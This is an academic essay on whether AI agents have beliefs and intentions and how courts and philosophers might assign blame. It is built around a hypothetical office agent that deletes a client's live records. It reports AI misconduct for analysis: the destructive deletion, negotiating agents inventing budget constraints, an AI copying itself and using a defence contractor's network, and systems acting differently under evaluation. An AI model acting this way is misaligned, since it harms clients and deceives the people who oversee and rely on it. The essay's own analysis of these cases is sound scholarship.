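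The other worry, which they consider potentially the most serious, is instability. Small changes in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They reply that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

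If the first reply is right and every session is a new agent, each of the bookkeeping firm's reruns tests an agent similar to the one that deleted the records, not that agent itself. This is probably good enough when the agents all behave alike, but it is weak evidence when they don't. The second reply makes the agent's own explanations less trustworthy, because an agent that aims to please will tend to give whatever explanation the manager seems to want.

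Goldstein and Levinstein do not reach a firm verdict. They think the question will be easier to settle under the representationalist view, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and rather little behaviour to examine.

### The intention quotient

One research group has tried to turn behavioural evidence of intention into a number. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent does with the best and worst it could have done. They describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For a given outcome, software then computes three probabilities:

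- *P*, the probability that the agent's actual policy reaches the outcome (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state)
- *P*max, the probability under the policy most likely to reach it
- *P*min, the probability under the policy least likely to reach it

The intention quotient is (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). The quotient is 1 if the agent does everything possible to bring about the outcome, and 0 if the agent does everything possible to avoid it.

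Suppose the most careful policy would still lose the client's records with probability 0.1, the most destructive would lose them with probability 0.9, and the office agent's own policy loses them with probability 0.7. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the denominator, 0.8, the scope of agency. It measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. If the scope is tiny, even a high quotient is weak evidence, because the records would have been about equally likely to be lost whatever the agent did.

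They tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. If the average scope was at least 0.5, they counted an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In the original collision the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The researchers then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They did the same for two other cars.

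| Car | Scenes analysed | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | no verdict |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

This is a small-scale example of interpretivism, because it uses what the cars would do in other scenes to distinguish policies that look much alike in the original collision. *Towards Responsible AI* reports that the first car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, so the method gave the right answer in that case. But the test was easy because the researchers had built both the car and its world.

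The quotient is not the probability that the agent intended the outcome, and an agent acting at random could get a high quotient by chance. The thresholds are, in the thesis's words, "reasonable arbitrary choices". The quotient also depends on which policies are included in the comparison. The driving study excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If the bookkeeping firm likewise excluded agents that ask permission before every deletion, and the most careful remaining policy would lose the records with probability 0.5, the office agent's quotient would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 without any change in its behaviour.

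A high quotient also doesn't show whether an outcome was the agent's aim or a side effect. An agent that deletes the records only to free up space can score as highly for losing them as one that wants them gone. The firm could test this by offering the agent an equally easy way to free up space without deleting the records. If the agent chooses that option every time, losing the records was probably not its aim.

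The method also gives the wrong result when an agent mistakes one thing for another, because it doesn't model the agent's own beliefs. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they side with Davidson's principle of charity, because they use a model of the world as their model of what the agent knows. This assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate, which is false in a mix-up. An agent that mistakes the live records for the test copy may do everything possible to delete them, and its quotient for destroying the live records will then be close to 1.

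## The view that attitudes must be found inside the system

The intention quotient gives the wrong result when an agent mixes up records, because it leaves out what the agent took the records to be. A representationalist would look inside the agent for a state that meant "this is the test copy" and helped cause the command. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most philosophers of mind hold some form of representationalism about belief.

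### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, was impressed by how well everyday psychology works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes his example of a stranger who phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and promises to be on the 3 p.m. flight. Several days later, the stranger is there to meet him when he walks off the plane, though neither man needed to know anything about the other's brain.

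Dennett concluded from his story about the husband and the wine that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour. Fodor thought these patterns hold because beliefs and desires are inner states that have content and cause people to act. For example, John goes to the shop because he wants milk and believes the shop has some. An interpretivist like Dennett can agree that John goes because of his belief, so the success of everyday psychology doesn't by itself show that beliefs and desires are inner states.

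Fodor's more distinctive argument is about reasoning. When people reason from true thoughts, their conclusions are very often true too. It is puzzling that a physical object like a brain can do this. Alan Turing had shown how a machine could, by following rules about the shapes of symbols. Suppose a machine writes "Q" whenever it has already written "if P then Q" and "P". It can do this without understanding P or Q, but if the first two lines are true, the third will be too.

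Fodor proposed that a belief is a relation between a thinker and an inner representation whose parts are arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence. He called this code the language of thought. On his view, believing that the records are live and wanting them to be live involve the same inner sentence, which the system processes differently in each case. If the office agent had inner sentences meaning "if a folder holds this month's invoices, it is live" and "this folder holds this month's invoices", it could reach "this folder is live" by a purely mechanical step. An interpretivist can say that the agent drew this conclusion, but Fodor's theory also explains how it did so.

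### Dretske on content that makes a difference

An inner state could have a meaning and cause an action without its meaning affecting the action. Fred Dretske illustrated this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would also shatter if she sang nonsense at the same pitch. If the meaning of the agent's inner state were equally irrelevant to the delete command, it would be wrong to say the agent deleted the records because of what it believed.

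Dretske tried to explain how content could matter by starting with natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer reading carries information about temperature. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he held that a state carries the information that *p* if and only if the probability of *p* is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Believing that *p* can't be exactly the same as carrying the information that *p*, because beliefs can be false.

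He thought learning could fill the gap. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything with the same markings. The bird already had a visual state that occurred when such butterflies were around, but the state did not affect what it ate. Learning connected the state to avoidance because the state indicated poisonous butterflies. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the bird now behaves as it does. The state has also acquired the function of indicating poisonous butterflies, so when a harmless lookalike triggers it, the bird has made a mistake.

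Something similar could happen in a language model. If developers penalised a model in training for deleting live data, an activation pattern that indicated live data might come to suppress delete commands. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for theories of this kind to apply to it, even though training adjusts a model's weights in a chosen direction and mutation is random. If they are right, training history helps give an agent's states their content, as well as being evidence about what the agent tends to do.

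### Acting for a reason

The representationalist argument that matters most for blame comes from Donald Davidson, who also invented radical interpretation. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he pointed out that someone can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason.

Suppose a manager tells a clerk to delete a client's folder, and the clerk, who hates the client, deletes it. He had two reasons, the order and his hatred, and either one makes sense of what he did. But we would think much worse of him if he did it out of hatred than if he was doing his job and acted only because of the order. Davidson asked what makes it true that someone acted on one reason and not on another that he also had, and answered that the reason he acted on caused the action.

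An interpretivist will want to know what the clerk would have done without the order. If he would have left the folder alone, then he probably acted on the order. This test works in most cases, but it fails when the order and the hatred would each have been enough alone, because removing only one of them wouldn't change what he did. He could still have simply done what the manager said, without thinking about the client at all that afternoon. A representationalist can explain this as a fact about which state produced the act. An interpretivist can look for subtler differences in behaviour, such as whether the clerk would have warned the client if given the chance, or can accept that sometimes there is no fact about which reason he acted on. The second option is hard to accept when so much of the blame depends on which reason he acted on.

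However, attitudes can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson's example in "Freedom to Act" (1973) is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have been a reason for it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. An attitude has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

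An AI agent could do something similar. Suppose the office agent notices that deleting the live records would free up more space than anything else. It writes down the path to that folder, with a note to ask the manager about it, and goes on to delete the test copy. But as it writes the command, it copies the last path it wrote. Its aim of freeing up space and its belief about the live records both helped to cause the deletion, but it never decided to delete them. A log of its reasoning could look damning, because it would show the agent identifying the live records as the best target just before it deleted them. (The firm could test for this by rerunning the task with the paths in a different order. If the agent always deletes whichever folder it wrote down last, it probably made a slip.)

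The causal requirement depends on the kind of fault. If the agent mistook the live records for the test copy, that false belief must have helped to produce the command, or the mistake doesn't explain the deletion. If the agent knew the records were live and didn't care, it deleted them to free up space, and its knowledge didn't help to cause the deletion. For this kind of fault, it only needs to have had the belief at the time, in a form that could have stopped it if it had cared.

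Representationalists and interpretivists both cite Davidson. Representationalists emphasise his view that reasons are causes, and add that whatever causes an action must be something that can be found, while interpretivists emphasise his account of an interpreter who works from behaviour alone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and he said the same of beliefs. He reconciled these views by holding that every mental event is also a physical event, and so can cause things, but that no strict laws connect kinds of belief with kinds of brain state. If he was right, the clerk's reason did cause the deletion, but scientists might find no brain state shared by everyone who believes the same proposition. His argument therefore supports the claim that blame depends on causes, but not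 the stronger claim that every belief is a separate item in the head.

### How much structure a belief needs

Some representationalists do make the stronger claim. On a strict version, each attitude requires its own discrete state, as in Fodor's language of thought. On a moderate version, any internal structure with the right content and role is enough, even if it is spread over thousands of activations that also encode other things.

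The strict version of this view could turn out to imply that people have no beliefs. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some neural networks store everything they have learned in the same set of weights, so no separate part of the network stores the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no such things as beliefs. A strict representationalist would then have to say that no murderer ever knew what he was doing, and most people would sooner give up the strict version than accept that.

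Some AI agents may meet the strict standard more easily than humans do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that combine a language model with files that record, in English, what the agent has seen and what it wants. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked them what activities they would like. The sentences in its files can be true or false, they affect what it does, and we can predict its behaviour quite well using everyday psychology. These are roughly Fodor's conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents' language of thought is English.

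If the office agent kept a notes file with the line "folder B is the test copy", a strict representationalist might find its belief in that file. The line would count as a belief only if it affected the command, since an agent can write a note and then ignore it. The firm could check this by changing the line and running the task again.

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. The belief that the records are live typically comes from reading a listing. It leads to other beliefs, for example that the client would miss the records, and it stops someone who cares about the client from deleting them. The state can be made of any material that can play this role, so being made of silicon does not rule a system out. Functionalism lies between the two camps because it requires certain relations among inner states but can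 require very little about how those states are built.

How close functionalism is to either camp depends on where it gets its description of the role that mental states play. Lewis took the description from common sense. Fodor, also a functionalist, thought it should come from empirical psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think their agents do well by the common-sense standard, because designers built them to store and act on beliefs and desires much as people think humans do. The same agents might fail a standard based on the details of human psychology. Critics call this second standard chauvinistic, since it could rule out beliefs in intelligent aliens merely because they are unlike us. Common sense seems the better guide for blame, because clients and juries have the everyday notions of knowing and intending in mind.

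### Four conditions on a belief

A moderate representationalist still has to say which internal structures count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose researchers have trained a probe to read a pattern in the office agent's activations that seems to mean "these records are live". The better the pattern meets the four conditions, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

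Accuracy means the probe's readings are mostly true in cases where the model should get the answer right. The researchers would test this on folders whose status is obvious. If the probe often reads "not live" for a folder plainly labelled live, it has probably not found the agent's belief. The probe can pass this test even if the agent was wrong about the folder it deleted, just as Davidson's interpreter allows for mistakes once she has found agreement on plain matters.

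Accuracy isn't sufficient, because the probe may be detecting something else that live folders have in common, such as recent dates. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes which scored over 80% on simple factual statements fell to between 40% and 60% when statements containing "not" were added.

Requiring coherence would rule out a probe like that. If the probe classifies "these records are live" as true, it should classify "these records are not live" as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the result. Its results should also be consistent for combinations, such as "these records are live and the backup is a week old". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't think it is both even and odd. However, passing this test doesn't show that a pattern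 is the agent's belief, because a pattern that tracked what the manager thinks about the records could also pass.

The third condition, uniformity, requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. A probe that detects whether the agent believes a folder is live should also detect whether it believes the manager is on holiday. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic, because beliefs would be hard for researchers to find if each needed a different method. They accept that a model which tracked the truth in a piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense. A lack of uniformity would therefore be a poor defence for an agent that had plainly registered that these particular records were live.

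Use is closest to Davidson's requirement. The model must rely on the pattern, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to do. Researchers can test this by steering the pattern from "live" to "not live". A careful agent should become more willing to delete the folder. But an agent that didn't care about the client would delete it either way, and one that wanted to harm the client might no longer want to delete it. If researchers looked only at the delete command, they could miss the belief in an agent that knew the data was live and didn't care, which is one of the cases where people most want to blame it. They would have to look for other effects, such as whether the agent reports that live data is gone. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar problem about honesty. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two will say very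 different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that beliefs in general require internal representations. They look inside for practical reasons. In 2024, language models produced little behaviour to study, but researchers had full access to their activations. The first reason is weaker now that agents leave long records of what they did. Their conditions also apply only to a single moment. They leave open how a model's beliefs should fit together over time, so the conditions don't settle whether an agent that read on Monday that a folder was live still knew it on Friday.

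### Chalmers's thought log

Even a reliable probe for "these records are live" would leave most of the agent's psychology unknown. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to whole propositions. Researchers need to identify the proposition as well as the concepts in it, because an agent with "delete" and "live records" active could be representing "delete the live records" or "don't delete the live records". They also need to identify the agent's attitude to the proposition, because the agent might believe that the records are live, want them to be live, or be supposing that they are to see what would follow.

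Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about a model's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list its attitudes as they change. In a simple mix-up, the log might look like this:

- Goal: free up space on the server.
- Judgment (credence 0.95): this folder is the test copy.
- Goal: delete this folder.
- Action: delete this folder.

If the second line read "this folder holds the client's live records", the log would suggest that the agent deleted them knowingly. If the agent's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that this was the test copy were only 0.6, the deletion would look reckless, because the agent would have gone ahead despite serious doubt.

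No log could be complete, because an agent that believes the records are live arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences, such as that the records are live or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgments that are active at the time, or only the most significant attitudes. A list of attitudes also wouldn't show which of them led to the action. The climber's log would contain his want, his belief and the loosening of his hands, and it would look the same as a murderer's. Chalmers therefore describes an extension called reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it.

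Goals and credences are harder to detect than beliefs. To train a probe for a belief, researchers need examples where they already know the right answer. They can check whether a folder is live by looking at it, but they have no similar way to check what the model wants, or whether it is 60% or 95% sure. This is a problem for applying the Model Penal Code, because purpose depends on what the agent was aiming at and recklessness on how much risk it was aware of. Detecting beliefs would help most with the Code's category of knowledge. Chalmers thinks nobody yet has a broad and reliable method for detecting any of these attitudes, and he expects the work to take decades.

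Chalmers doesn't require a language of thought, so his proposal suits the moderate version of representationalism. He also suggests avoiding arguments about whether AI systems have minds by using broader notions of goals and representations that apply even to thermostats. These notions may be all a safety engineer needs, but nobody blames a thermostat, so someone who used such a log to blame the office agent would still have to show that its goals and judgments were of the kind that blame requires.

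### Blaming people without brain scans

One objection to representationalism is that people have always blamed each other without looking inside anyone's head. If a jury can decide from a clerk's emails and browsing history that he knew the records were live, it seems unfair to demand more evidence for a machine.

A representationalist can reply that the jury already knows a great deal about how the clerk's mind works, because its members are human too and can assume that he sees, remembers and forgets in roughly the way they do. They rely on this knowledge to interpret his behaviour when he turns pale and says "I thought that was the test copy". Similarly, a mechanic can diagnose a familiar engine by its sound, but would learn much less from the same sound in a machine she had never seen. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models have a very different architecture from the human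 brain and don't share our evolutionary or cultural history. They overstate the point about culture a little, since models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. But this training also makes the models' apologies less trustworthy, because that writing includes thousands of apologies they could imitate.

Courts also look beyond behaviour when they have reason to doubt that a human defendant's mind was working normally. Defendants who say they were sleepwalking have offered sleep studies as evidence, because behaviour that usually shows awareness may not show it in a sleepwalker.

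This reply doesn't require anyone to know neuroscience. People in ancient Athens knew almost nothing about brains, but they could reasonably assume that their neighbours were built much like themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires, even if we were unsure whether they were conscious. If so, we don't always need to assume that others are built like us to know that they have attitudes. A representationalist could answer that a long and varied record of intelligent behaviour would be good evidence of the right kind of inner states.

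The reply gives the bookkeeping firm a good reason to look inside its agent if it can, especially when its only evidence is one command and an apology. It doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are inner states. An interpretivist can agree that a model's apology is weaker evidence than a clerk's, and conclude that the firm should run more tests before blaming the agent.

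## The legal view that responsibility can be assigned without settling the question

The bookkeeping firm's client could sue before anyone has rerun the agent or trained a probe. A court could order the firm to pay for carelessness or breach of contract without asking whether the agent believed anything. Some lawyers think courts can go on like this and leave the dispute about attitudes to philosophers. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a simple report on an inner state. On their view, a court should ask whether treating the AI's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular legal rule, not whether the AI really has intentions.

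### What intent does in law

In contract law, intent separates binding promises from jokes and small talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, Zehmer signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable person would have taken him to be serious. Lawyers call this an objective standard, whereas a subjective standard would have depended on what Zehmer actually had in mind. Objective standards are easy to apply to software. US statutes on electronic contracts allow programs to make a contract that no human reviews, and Gervais and Nay think the decision to deploy the program supplies the intent.

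Criminal law uses intent to allocate blame, through grades like those of the Model Penal Code. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, uses it to identify conduct that creates special risks and so brings wider liability and fewer defences. Someone who knows that harm is substantially certain counts as intending it, even if he would have preferred to avoid it. A manufacturer's deliberate design choices can also be treated as a substitute for an intention to harm. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case brought after a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot took his own life. At an early stage, the court considered whether the company's design decisions had created an unreasonable risk, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

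Gervais and Nay's evidence for their general claim is uneven. *Lucy v. Zehmer* shows that the law can hold people to intentions they may not have had. But for criminal law, they rely partly on the fact that juries infer intent from circumstances, and inferring intent is different from making it up. One of the cases they cite, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), seems to count against them. Morissette took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he thought they had been abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had intended to steal. His belief about the casings mattered, just as it matters whether the office agent mistook the live records for the test copy.

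### How companies know things

Companies are a better example for Gervais and Nay. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, yet American courts have convicted companies of crimes for over a century. They do this by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's, or by adding together what several employees knew. Suppose one bank clerk knows that a customer has withdrawn a large amount of cash, and another knows that the bank must report withdrawals of that size. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, which a federal appeals court accepted in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank is treated as knowing both facts even if no single employee does.

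The doctrine would be easy to extend to AI. If one copy of the office agent read on Monday that a folder was live, and another copy deleted it on Friday, a court could say that the system as a whole knew the folder was live. This would give the firm a good reason to make its agents share information. But it would be strange to blame the system for knowingly deleting the folder if whatever registered it as live played no part in the decision to delete it.

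The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies really have intentions. He based this on a company's internal decision structure, which consists of the organisation chart that says who decides what and the rules that turn people's decisions into the company's own. If three executives with the right authority vote to join a price-fixing cartel, in line with company policy, the company has joined it intentionally. If a salesman fixes prices on his own, it hasn't, although customers might see the same prices either way.

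An investigator has to read minutes, policies and memos to tell these cases apart, and those records are a kind of internal evidence. So French's account is a poor precedent for ignoring what is inside an AI. It suggests the firm should start with what people can read, such as the agent's instructions, its permissions and any notes it kept, and then examine the activations.

### Five factors for AI conduct

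Gervais and Nay want courts to weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose its own means. The manager asked only for free space, so the choice of folder was the agent's own.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept going. The case would be stronger if the agent had been refused permission to delete the folder and had found a way round.
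- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers made it easy to trust, for example by having it sound expert or sympathetic.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did. If nobody can, then demanding proof of what a particular human intended may let everyone off.
- **Deployment context:** whether people used it somewhere risky, such as in finance or healthcare, or with children.

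Only the first two are evidence about what the agent was trying to do. The agent is no more likely to have meant to destroy the records if its developers can't explain it or if the records were financial. Including such factors would be a serious flaw in a test for detecting intentions, but Gervais and Nay are giving courts reasons to treat conduct as intentional. They accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. They don't consider the AI itself a candidate for blame, so responsibility falls on developers, deployers and users.

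Taken alone, though, the opacity factor has an odd consequence. If researchers looked inside the agent and found that it had known exactly what it was deleting, its behaviour would be less opaque, so this factor would give a court less reason to call the deletion intentional.

### The two experiments

Gervais and Nay also report two experiments designed to test whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a web server that checks who is using it. The agent ran into missing software, files it had no permission to change, a network port already in use, and settings that became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random across fifty trials. The measures included how many approaches the agent tried, how long it persisted before giving up, and how often it drifted to a different goal.

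The agent never drifted to a different goal. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and when it gave up, it acknowledged what had stopped it. In several of those trials, it had already written complete code that the sabotaged environment couldn't run. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure were present than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were impossible, so the agent abandoned the broken tools and started again, sometimes in another programming language.

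In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template. Every session ended in agreement, typically within half the permitted rounds, and the agents introduced terms not in their instructions. They also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, which Gervais and Nay call strategic misrepresentation.

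Gervais and Nay say the experiments took place in controlled conditions, tested only some aspects of autonomy and don't represent all AI systems. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They see this as a further sign of how autonomous agents have become, but it is also a reason to be careful with the results. The paper doesn't name the model tested or give the success rates, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the surprising result about severe failures.

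Even if the results are reliable, persistence shows little about what an agent knows. An agent that never stops trying to free up space can still mistake live records for a test copy. The invented budget ceilings are also ambiguous, since they could be lies, or the agents could have been producing the kind of thing negotiators say in their training data without representing it as false. Deciding between these would require a theory of attitudes. Gervais and Nay don't need to decide, because the law of agency generally holds a principal liable for an agent's misrepresentations within the scope of the agent's authority.

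The results may be more useful as evidence about people. A company that knows its agents work around obstacles and bluff in negotiations can't easily claim to be surprised when they harm a customer by doing so. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and Gervais and Nay think studies like theirs make it harder for companies to deny they were aware. They add that courts could treat a company that deliberately avoided testing its agents as if it had known what the tests would have shown.

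### Measuring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way of scoring such behaviour. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** it behaves as if it has a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts things that nobody told it to start.
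- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together.

Evaluators would rate the system on planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and stress tests that disrupt its work. Its score would be the average of the five ratings. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, a score from 1 up to 2 at level 1, from 2 up to 3 at level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 at level 3, and anything higher at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer and scores about 3.0. They think the lawyer should have to approve important clauses at that level.

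The intention quotient, described earlier, concerns one outcome, such as the loss of the records. This test concerns a system's general tendencies, so it can't show whether the office agent knew what it was deleting on a particular afternoon. The equal weighting would also be a problem for anyone who used the score to assign blame. Take two invented agents:

| | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Temporal commitment | Coherence | Score | Level |
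|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Agent B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |

Agent A has no idea what its actions will lead to, while Agent B anticipates the consequences of its own actions very well. If both destroyed a client's records, Agent B would be more likely to have done so knowingly, even though Agent A has the higher level of intentionality.

Chiappetta and Mahari intend the levels as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, and Agent A may well need more. But they also suggest that developers could reduce a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. This would lower the system's score, and might produce an agent that deletes things without working out what will happen next. They describe the test as a proposal that has not yet been validated, and warn that human raters might disagree and that systems might behave differently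 under evaluation.

### Judging the humans by objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the claim that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability required an intention, companies could escape it by handing work to AI. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by holding the people who design and use AI to objective standards, usually reasonable care. They also think nobody should owe a lower duty of care because an AI agent has replaced a human one. For example, if a careful human clerk would have checked a folder before deleting it, a bookkeeping firm couldn't defend itself by saying that it had used an AI program instead.

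Ayres and Balkin would sometimes have the law ascribe intentions to AI, although their title describes AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Where a legal rule requires intention, they would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Gervais and Nay class them with those who deny that machines have intentions at all, but in practice the two pairs' proposals would mostly hold the same people liable.

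Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the reasons for subjective standards, which depend on a person's state of mind, don't apply to AI programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone of making threats unless he had some understanding that his words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging how others would take their words. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. So if a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent this, as a court might with a defective product.

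However, a company that feared being sued over its chatbot's false statements might make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, even when its answers would be true. Requiring companies to take only reasonable precautions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

*Operational Agency* offers a way to trace the human fault. It uses an AI's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. It then places these on a map of how the people and programs affected one another. In its main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The victim can't sue the programs, the user asked for something innocent, and the developer can say that the AI has plenty of lawful uses. But the AI's design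 might show that the developer let it create other agents without any check on what they copied.

This works well when a feature reflects somebody's choice. If the office agent could delete folders without asking for confirmation, someone probably decided to allow it. But its tendency to delete records to free disk space might be an accident of training that no one noticed. In that case, it would be weak evidence that any human intended or foresaw the loss.

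### Sanctions on the AI itself

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that holding humans liable will be enough, because AI agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. They want the law to give AIs incentives directly. They argue that a competent agent will refrain from a harmful act if the penalty would set back its goals more than the act would advance them. The agent needs to have goals only in the sense that it reliably acts as if it were pursuing them. They call the argument purely pragmatic and say it doesn't depend on consciousness.

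A penalty must also reach the right AI, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves and disappear. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI speed up his home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

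The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A court could then fine the A-corp without finding out which copy caused the harm.

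Like Smart's forward-looking view of responsibility, the proposal depends on whether a motive would have changed what the agent did. Gervais and Nay reject assigning guilt to a system that can't be punished, deterred or shamed, and say that its developer or deployer would bear the cost anyway. But whether AIs can be deterred is partly an empirical question. Researchers could give agents a budget they need for their task, deduct damages from it, and see whether the agents take more care.

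Another objection draws on legal history. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a human owner, but an owner who left every decision to AIs might have little to tell a court about why the AIs acted as they did.

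### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when only its software had acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After changing some passwords in April 2017, it forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, and orders became scarce. The exchange's system then treated two traders who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

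That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the firm's software to use a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if it had too few other prices to work from. The market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the traders had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known this. But no human at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening. The majority therefore examined the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running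 and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the trades stood.

Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought the court should ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades were made. He thought any human trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he immediately emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a human looking at each deal, and that it would be artificial to imagine one.

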